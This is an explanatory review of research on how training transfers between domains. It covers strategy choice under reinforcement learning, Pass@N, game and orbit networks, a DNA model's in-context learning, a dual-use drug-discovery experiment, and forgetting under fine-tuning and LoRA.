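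Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming and raised its score on the 2024 AIME math exam from 33.1% to 46.2%. But its scores for calling tools and following instructions fell a little further.

### Fewer solution methods, and some unfamiliar ones

To see what the training had changed, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after it. They took 16 responses from each version and had another language model sort them by *route*, the basic strategy of a solution. Simplifying a formula and trying every possible case are different routes to the same answer. A second model checked the sorting.

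After training, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. One programming question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given number of positions apart in a list. The base model used three routes, one of which kept a sorted list and looked up the nearest values. All 16 of the trained model's responses used the sorted list.

In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used an approach that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one case, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a text, whereas 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a faster search through a sorted list. Such an approach may not be new to the model. If the base model uses an approach 2% of the time, there is a 72% chance that 16 responses will not contain it. A second set of 16 base responses would show how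 many unseen approaches appear without the additional training.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

The researchers explain these changes with a simplified model in which solving a problem has two stages. Given a problem *x*, the language model first chooses a strategy *z* and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

π(*z*, *y* | *x*) = π(*z* | *x*) · π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

The first factor on the right is the probability of choosing the strategy, and the second is the probability of the answer given that strategy. Training can improve a score by changing either factor. The theorem about transfer concerns the choice of strategy.

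Each problem has a fixed list of features, φ(*x*), and two problems are similar to the extent that their features overlap:

*c*(*x*′, *x*ᵢ) = ⟨φ(*x*′), φ(*x*ᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(*x*ᵢ)‖²

Here *x*′ is a new problem and *x*ᵢ is a training problem. Suppose training has doubled the probability of a strategy on a training problem. Before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the strategy's probability on the new problem also doubles if the overlap is 1, grows by a factor of √2 if the overlap is 0.5, and doesn't change if the overlap is 0. With many training problems, the factors multiply.

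As training continues, these factors favour the strategies that work on the most, and the most similar, training problems. The *support* of a strategy is the sum of *c*(*x*′, *x*ᵢ) over the training problems that it can solve. Let *S* be the set of strategies with the highest support and *M* the set that actually works on the new problem. According to the theorem, in the long run

probability of choosing a working strategy = π₀(*S* and *M*) / π₀(*S*)

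where π₀ is the base model's probability for the new problem. Only the strategies in *S* survive, and the base model's preferences among them stay the same.

Take three strategies, which are algebra, systematic search and recalling a fact. Algebra and search both solve each of two training problems, but recall solves neither. A new problem overlaps with them by 0.6 and 0.4:

| Strategy | Base probability | Support | Probability after training |
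|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Search | 0.2 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that these numbers apply to two new problems and that the model always succeeds when it uses a suitable strategy. On a scheduling problem that only search can solve, its success rate rises from 20% to 40%. On a question about the history of chemistry that only recall can answer, its success rate falls from 50% to zero, because the model no longer uses recall even though it still stores the fact.

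A small change in the training problems can reverse the benefit. If the second training problem is too large for search, the support for search falls to 0.6, leaving only algebra, and the scheduling problem becomes unsolvable too. Two language models may also represent the same problem with different features. Their overlaps would then differ, which could explain why Qwen and Gemma diverged.

The theorem needs strong assumptions: the features stay fixed, the training problems do not overlap with each other, and training continues until the probabilities settle, with only a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model. Real training stops earlier, so strategies become rarer but don't disappear. Cheng, Huang and colleagues show that their results are compatible with the theorem, but they did not measure the overlaps and use them to predict the gains and losses in advance. The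 theorem also assumes that all tasks share a library of strategies. It can explain how reuse would lead to transfer, but it doesn't show whether language models contain such a library.

### New ability or easier access to an old one?

When a score rises, the model may have learned something new, or it may now use more reliably what it could already do. The usual test is to allow many attempts. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and *Pass@N* is the share that it solves at least once in *N* attempts. If its chance of success on a problem is *p*, then

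chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.2% of the time. Training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt triples, from 15% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the base model's average chance of solving them is 94%, while the trained model's cannot exceed 50% because it never solves the second.

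Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 and argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions easier to find. That year, Liu and colleagues reported that longer training can increase the number of problems a model can solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both patterns after training Qwen on mathematics.

| Test | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 1,024 attempts, before | 1,024 attempts, after |
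|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Each AIME figure is based on 30 problems. The 2024 decline came from two problems, one of which the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Lucky guesses also become more likely as attempts increase. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A correct answer among many attempts therefore does not always show that the model can solve a problem.

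The BoxNet result is harder to dismiss. In one problem, Gemma had to move one of three boxes to a neighbouring square before moving all three to their targets. It failed in all 1,024 attempts before the mathematics training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Its original chance of success may not have been zero, but with 95% confidence it was below 0.3%, so training raised it at least 250-fold, which for a user amounts to a new ability.

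Training can also reduce performance just as sharply. Qwen had written a correct and fast program for one problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, every program it wrote for that problem ran out of time. On another problem, its successes rose from 0 to 74.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the subject. On AIME, their smaller trained model lost its advantage over the base model at 64 attempts, but on zebra puzzles both trained models solved more than their base models. They infer that training brings out mathematical ability the model already has, but teaches it logic that was rare in its earlier training. They also found that making the trained model's responses more varied improves its results over many attempts, so a shrinking advantage may partly reflect how researchers sample the responses.

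The theory of strategy choice weakens the inference from either pattern. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove that changing only the probabilities of existing strategies can raise or lower success over a given number of attempts. For example, a model can seem to have gained an ability when a strategy it already had rises in probability from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100, because the chance of seeing that strategy at least once in 1,024 attempts goes from 23% to almost 100%.

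A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so even one with random weights could in principle write any proof. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts than whether it can solve a problem at all. It is also useful to ask whether the model can combine familiar steps into solutions it practically never found before. Reinforcement learning can clearly increase the success rate by a large factor. The evidence that it leads to new combinations is weaker, because a solution that looks new may only have been rare before training.

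### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the computer security skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on one of the company's security benchmarks, where an earlier model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

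Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suspects that targeted training explains the jump. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer who leaves security problems out of the training may still end up with a model that is very good at them. If Millidge is right, leaving them out might do much more to limit the skill.

The controlled studies make both accounts plausible. Security work depends heavily on programming, which is one of the subjects that improved after training on others. The earlier model's two successes also show that it could already succeed, but rarely did, and in that situation a small change in a model's habits can greatly raise its score. Gemma's improvement at moving boxes shows that training on a different subject can produce a jump this large, at least on a single problem. But most of the largest gains on whole tests came from practising the tested subject itself, as with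 the logic puzzles of Yang and colleagues.

Both accounts could be true, depending on what counts as explicit training. A company may have no programme for teaching security skills but still train a model on software problems that include finding and repairing dangerous flaws. The pretraining text may also contain a lot about security. In either case, the skill would not have come from general reasoning alone.

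Outsiders with access to the model can test it on new problems and compare how much it improved in security with how much it improved in other demanding kinds of programming. A much larger improvement in security makes targeted training more likely, though security might simply benefit more from general progress. Outsiders can't tell from the finished model whether it had targeted training, because different training could produce the same scores.

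The training records would provide better evidence. An independent auditor could search the pretraining text and the reinforcement learning problems for security material, then test saved versions of the model to find when the skill appeared. Researchers could also train an open model on general programming with all security problems removed and measure its security skills before and after. This experiment would show whether such transfer is possible, but not whether it happened in Mythos Preview.

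## Does a system trained only on narrow data become a general problem-solver?

The models in the experiments on mathematics and puzzles had all first learned from a very wide range of text, so their gains in other subjects are weak evidence of what a network would learn from one domain alone. Networks trained only on board games, planetary orbits or DNA provide better evidence.

### One training method, three separate players

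AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned. Its network receives a position *s* and computes

(*p*, *v*) = *f*(*s*)

where *p* gives a probability for each move and *v* estimates the result of the game. A search procedure simulates continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The program starts from random weights, with no knowledge except the rules, and plays against itself. Gradient descent then moves *p* towards the choices of the search and *v* towards the actual results.

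The researchers changed only one of AlphaZero's settings between games, scaling the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and lost none of the 100 games they played. In shogi, it overtook the champion program in under two hours.

As with AlphaGo, only the training method is general. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that the input and output layers also differed between games.

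Each network is limited to its own game partly by its input format, since a chess network has no suitable way to receive a Go position. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) reports tests of networks that can handle boards of different sizes, in which success still depended on how closely the games' rules matched. A network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, won 97% of its test games at full shogi without any further training. Transfer also generally worked between games in which players try to complete a line. But many networks trained on Diagonal Hex and then on the related game Hex lost most of their games against networks trained only on Hex.

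### Boards and plans inside game networks

Narrow training can produce elaborate internal structure. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that the network never received the rules or saw a board. It still predicted legal moves very accurately, even when the researchers left large parts of the tree of possible games out of its training data, so it was not simply recalling games.

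A probe could decode the board from the network's activity. To find out whether the network used this information, Kenneth Li and colleagues changed the activity so that it encoded a different disc on one square. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Later work supports the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features. However, a 2024 re-analysis found that an Othello network works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", much like the one Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic. A network can therefore have a usable record of the board without a compact procedure for updating it.

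In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) found signs of planning in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested the network without the program's search procedure, using activation patching to replace its internal activity at particular squares in selected puzzles. Replacing the activity at squares that mattered for a later move in the best continuation disrupted the choice of the current move far more than replacing it at most other squares.

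In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers had not given it a planning procedure. The researchers found directions in its internal activity that encoded where it would later walk and push boxes, and adding such directions to that activity made it follow a different route.

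These interventions show that the networks use the plans or boards they encode. But neither planning study got the mechanism to work outside its own game, and a network that looks ahead in chess may depend on features that exist only in chess. Researchers have tested whether the Othello board representation helps with new questions about the same game.

### Predicting orbits without using Newton's law

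Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later explained these paths with a law of force that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes a similar advance.

A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had up to ten planets, whose positions were recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the model's *R*², the share of variation that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. It could also continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

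According to Newton, the next position depends on the *state* of the system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues developed an *inductive bias probe* to test whether a model relies on such a state when it learns something new. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test retrains the model itself.

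The procedure is easiest to follow in Othello, where the state is the board and different sequences of moves can lead to the same one:

- The researchers assign each board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
- They fine-tune the model on 100 examples, each consisting of a sequence of moves and the label of the resulting board.
- They record the model's predictions for other sequences.
- They repeat this 100 times with new labels, always starting from the original model.

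The labels are arbitrary, so most of the predictions have no right answer. But if the model generalises according to the board, two sequences that produce the same board should receive the same prediction every time. Sequences that produce different boards should often receive different predictions. Before rescaling, the two scores are

respects state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

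Both scores are necessary, because a model that always answers 1 would respect every state without distinguishing any.

An orbit's state varies continuously, so the researchers replaced the labels with simple numerical functions of the state. They checked whether the transformer made similar predictions for orbits in similar states, and compared it with an *oracle*, a simple model that received the true state directly. The transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

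They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force, which follows directly from the state:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. In a larger test with about 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same analysis of the oracle's predictions recovered the correct law all five times.

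Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has a representation it can readily apply to a new problem. Vafa and colleagues describe the transformer as behaving as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. More varied training doesn't guarantee success either. When they gave three general reasoning models from 2025 the orbits and about 2% of the forces, without identifying them as forces, most of the models' predictions of the remaining forces were poor.

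### Partial transfer in Othello

The results for Othello are more mixed. The next table compares a transformer trained on 20 million games with one of the same architecture that started from random weights. In the first two rows, 1 is a perfect score. The other rows show each model's accuracy after it trained on new questions about the board.

| Test | Random start | Trained on Othello first |
|---|---|---|
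| Respects state | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishes state | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning Othello did not help the transformer on the inductive bias probe and lowered one score, but it helped considerably on the new questions. The probe's small, arbitrary datasets are a harsher test than a question about the number of discs, so a low score does not mean that nothing carries over. Vafa and colleagues found that, across the architectures they tested, models with better probe scores also tended to do better on the new questions.

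They also found a likely reason for the low scores. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often placed discs incorrectly but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Predicting legal moves requires no more detail than that, so the training task had apparently determined which parts of the board the network represented well.

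### Was the physics missing, or did retraining erase it?

Fine-tuning changes the model that it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this explains the result on orbits. They repeated the experiment and compared ways of obtaining the force from the transformer on 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in its training:

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
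|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining every weight | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The unchanged model evidently contained considerable information about force that a linear probe could not find in the coordinates. Retraining every weight changed the deeper layers most and weakened their representation of speed and distance, but information about mass remained. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

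That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than it fits the larger test. In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on thousands of systems with different star masses, and it still produced no sensible law. A successful probe also doesn't show that the transformer uses force to predict orbits.

Retraining can also make a network seem to have already learned something it hadn't. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict simulations of exploding stars, but none predicted them well. A linear probe on the unchanged networks estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of about 140%. Retraining every weight cut the error to 18%, so the networks had probably learned the quantity during retraining.

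In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the original failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up.

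They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough in Newton's physics because they determine where a planet is and how fast it is moving. As with the small transformers of Christensen and colleagues, shortening the window changed the internal structure the model learned.

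The model with the longer window predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the representation that is less useful for other physics problems. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would work in truly unfamiliar situations.

Intervening on a narrow model gives stronger evidence that it can use a physical quantity. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) studied DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict its surroundings, trained only on video of a pendulum. The models developed an internal quantity that resembled energy and stayed almost constant, but it drifted over long predictions. Correcting the drift improved predictions 50 steps ahead in every model trained on a pendulum that loses no energy, while random corrections of the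 same size usually made predictions worse. This comparison matters because researchers could also decode something like energy from networks with random weights.

Such successes may depend on simple environments. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probed leading models of this type and concluded that current training objectives do not lead them to learn their environments' dynamics faithfully. Even a perfect representation of energy would make a pendulum model useful only for other problems in mechanics.

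### A DNA model that infers new rules

The strongest evidence that training on narrow data can produce a more general system comes from genetics. Evo2 is a family of models trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, which has only four possible letters. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models could work out an unfamiliar rule from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. Large language models have this ability, called *in-context learning*, which some researchers attribute to special properties of human language.

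The test used 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another. One rule flips every digit and then sets the first four to zero, so that 01011100 becomes 00000011. The researchers chose two DNA letters at random to represent 0 and 1 and a third to separate the examples. For comparison, they gave the same problems, written in arbitrary digits, to the Qwen3 language models.

Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion weights solved over 40% of the problems, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion, solved almost 35%. All three did better than always guessing the most common answer among the examples. On the rule above, the largest Evo2 model was right in seven of eight trials.

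These results do not show that Evo2 reasons better than Qwen3. The test resembled Evo2's training data, long sequences of very few symbols, whereas Qwen3 rarely encounters long strings of the same few digits. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the researchers wrote the problems in ordinary zeros and ones, but its pretraining data may have included such problems. Breslow and colleagues therefore treat their result as proof that a DNA model can learn from examples, not as a general ranking of the two models.

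Evo2 therefore showed some general problem-solving ability, but only on simple tasks. It was nearly perfect when the answer was always the same, but its accuracy fell to about 20% when the answer depended on all eight digits. A person also had to translate each problem into DNA letters and supply dozens of solved examples.

Breslow and colleagues suggest that in-context learning arises whenever a large model learns to predict data that is rich in patterns. A model trained on Lee and colleagues' cellular automata similarly has to infer a new rule for each sequence, whereas Othello games all follow the same rules. The variety of patterns may therefore matter more than whether the data covers one subject, though nobody has yet tested this by varying the patterns in DNA data while keeping the amount the same.

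### Unintended uses of a narrow system

A system limited to one domain can still serve a purpose its developers never intended. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports an experiment with a system that proposes molecules as possible medicines. The system normally rewards predicted medical usefulness and penalises predicted toxicity. When the researchers changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, the system proposed many molecules that it predicted to be highly poisonous, including known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules and published the exercise as a warning.

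The system did not need general ability for this, because a program that steers away from poisons must be able to predict which molecules are poisonous, and the same predictions can steer it towards them. The difference was the objective, which people changed. Similarly, someone could use a chess network's estimates to choose the worst move in every position, but the network still could not play Go.

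Training on narrow data may limit the kinds of problem a system can solve, but the system could still be used for many different purposes. A drug-discovery system that cannot write computer viruses is safer in that respect, but its developers still need to control who can change its objective.

### Where the evidence runs out

For board games and simple physics, the evidence supports the claim that training on narrow data produces a narrow system. The networks developed internal representations of boards, plans and physical quantities, but what transferred mostly helped with closely related games or new questions about the same domain, often only after more training. These studies give no evidence that a chess network is becoming able to do unrelated tasks such as writing contracts.

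The evidence is much weaker for larger models. The orbit model had 109 million weights, and most of the game networks were similar in size or smaller. Evo2 is closer in scale to language models, and it also showed the broadest ability of the narrow systems. Its accuracy on the binary rules jumped between 1 and 7 billion weights but hardly changed between 7 and 40 billion. Three sizes on one kind of test are too few to tell whether larger models would stay at that level or begin to solve harder problems.

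Domains that involve people could also produce different results. A model trained only on driving has to predict whether a pedestrian has seen the car, and a model trained on negotiations has to predict what the other side wants. To do this well, these models might need representations of attention, intentions and beliefs, which would be useful for many other tasks. They might instead rely on cues such as the angle of a pedestrian's head, just as the Othello models relied on whatever was enough to determine the legal moves. The experiments on games and orbits can't settle this, because orbits don't involve people and the games only require modeling how people choose moves.

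Text about one subject usually contains information about others. Medical records, for example, include grammar, arithmetic, descriptions of family life and reports of people's motives. A company could call a model trained on them a medical model, but its data would be much broader than a list of Othello moves. Strict filtering would reduce this variety, but the remaining text may not be enough to learn some specialised skills.

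Breslow and colleagues' method could help test these cases. For example, researchers could train a large model only on driving data and then, without further training, give it unfamiliar problems in the same format, along with solved examples. They would also need a control model trained on equally large but less varied data to tell whether any general ability came from the variety of the data or its scale.

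## Does specialising a general model take away its other abilities?

A company that wants an assistant for tax returns usually takes a general language model and fine-tunes it on tax examples. This often lowers the model's scores on other tasks, which researchers call *forgetting*. Enough forgetting would turn a general model into a narrow one. But an ability the model no longer shows may still be in its weights, and a little further training could bring it back.

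### Why new training disturbs old abilities

Suppose a network has one unit and two weights, both equal to 1, and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It has learned an old task, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. The new task is to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, the slope of the loss for *w*₂ is also zero, and gradient descent changes only *w*₁, from 1 to 3. The network now solves the new task but gives 4 on the old one. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but gradient descent doesn't find them because the training data no longer contains an example of the old task that would change *w*₂.

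The same thing can happen in a language model wherever old and new tasks depend on the same weights. Developers can counteract it by mixing examples of the old tasks into the new data, and some datasets already contain such material. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on four datasets for programming and mathematics. A collection of mathematical web pages, written largely in ordinary English, caused the least forgetting.

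Average scores can hide forgetting. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before and after fine-tuning may have lost 100 answers and gained 100 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models question by question. They also subtracted the losses that guessing alone would produce. For questions with *k* options, they estimate these as

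losses by chance = (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the accuracy before and after. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, the result is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, or 30 questions, so about 70 of the 100 lost answers were ones the model had really known.

Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, with less in larger models. Some of the models were general ones that their developers had specialised by training them on large amounts of code or mathematics. The mathematics models forgot more than the code models, but neither kind came close to losing its general knowledge.

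### Removed or only suppressed?

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly one more time than a, so a model could keep counting a and add 1. Models that had rarely counted b during pretraining relied on this shortcut, and they seemed to have lost the ability to count a. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count a again but became worse at counting b. The researchers call such a small change on top of an intact ability a *wrapper*. Fine-tuning with higher learning rates altered the original computation more.

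The speed of relearning is further evidence. Fine-tuned models with plenty of earlier practice at counting b learned to count a again within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps, and models that had only ever counted b needed 4,500 and a higher learning rate. The shortcut models' advantage is modest, so the result from deleting neurons is better evidence in their case.

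Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models to stop writing children's stories with a plot twist. A classifier then detected twists in 12% of the stories from one such model, the same share as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. The control model had caught up after 3,000 steps, so the first model's advantage was that it learned to write twists faster at first.

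Fine-tuning may also change which task a model infers from a prompt, as Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2023. This explanation resembles the theory of strategy choice, in which a model stops using recall but still stores the facts. Harmon and colleagues observed something similar. When asked who was the president of the United States, a model specialised for programming might answer and then continue with code, so the test's scoring missed the answer. Including a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

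Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied an ability that fine-tuning improved. They gave models a list of objects in seven boxes and asked what a particular box contained. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, and its circuit for this task consisted of 72 attention heads. The researchers then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing every other head's activity with its average.

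| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic (low-rank update) | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored close to zero. The arithmetic models had extended the old circuit to 175 heads, roughly including the original 72. Copying activity from the fine-tuned circuits into Llama-7B also improved its answers, so the fine-tuned models and Llama-7B still used compatible representations. This experiment shows fine-tuning building on an existing circuit but does not test what happens to abilities that get worse.

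Recent work suggests that suppression and removal can occur together. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes models that lose access to old facts when they start learning new ones. Recall of the old facts then recovers, even though training continues only on new facts, and later declines permanently. In a pretrained language model, the researchers restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. They conclude that forgetting combines a reversible loss of access, shared by many facts, with a slow erosion of individual facts.

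Suppression therefore seems common after short fine-tuning at a low learning rate, while longer or more aggressive training can do lasting damage. The models whose internals Jain and Prakash examined had at most 7 billion weights, so it is still uncertain how the balance between suppression and lasting damage shifts in much larger models.

### Updating fewer weights

Developers can restrict how fine-tuning changes a model. The best-known method is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight table *W* and adds a correction made from two much narrower tables:

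*W*′ = *W* + γ*AB*

The number γ scales the correction. If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a *rank* of 16, *A* has 16 columns and *B* has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many. The correction can change a layer's output only along 16 directions.

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. The table shows results after training on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical text, with a high LoRA rank of 256. The general tests covered common sense and school science.

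| Training text | Method | Best score on the new skill | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Code | LoRA | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 29.3% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics | LoRA | 20.3% | 61.6% |

LoRA learned somewhat less than full fine-tuning on code and forgot considerably less. It learned much less on mathematics and forgot almost as much. When the training data was programming questions with answers instead of raw code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the new skill and still forgot less.

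*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that an ordinary LoRA update, though small, can substantially lower performance on the original domain.

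### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best one they found was the *KL divergence* between the base model and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*y*) · log(π₀(*y*) / π(*y*))

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer *y*, π(*y*) is the fine-tuned model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The researchers averaged the result over the new task's inputs. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows quickly when the fine-tuned model gives almost no probability to answers that were likely under the base model.

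Their simplest experiment used a small network that sees a handwritten digit and may name any digit that is even or odd like the one in the picture. Suppose the picture shows a 4. Two fine-tuned models could both be 99% accurate but differ greatly in their divergence (the probabilities are invented for illustration):

| Answer | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating the label "2" |
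|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| "2" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| "7" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Divergence from the base model | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already gives, so the model largely keeps its old preference for "4" over "2", whereas training by imitation teaches it to use whatever label the examples contain.

In the digit experiment, the network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of this ability it lost. Divergence on the digits predicted the forgetting with an *R*² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics, science or using software tools, the *R*² for divergence was 0.71, which is useful but leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

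Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether divergence itself affects forgetting. They made labels for the digit task that allowed perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tried a form of reinforcement learning that ignores wrong answers instead of discouraging them. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, so reinforcement learning's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers.

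The researchers also prove that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning settles on the perfect solution closest to the base model. Their proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting slightly less well (*R*² of 0.93). They say they cannot explain why a large divergence on the new task damages old ones. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) offers a partial answer. In the same 3-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly. That study also found that divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

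### How much depends on the settings

Much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may come from badly chosen settings for supervised fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several earlier comparisons using different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). When they taught a model with 7 billion weights to use software tools, lowering both settings reduced its score on the new task by 1 percentage point but kept its score on the old tasks 9 points higher.

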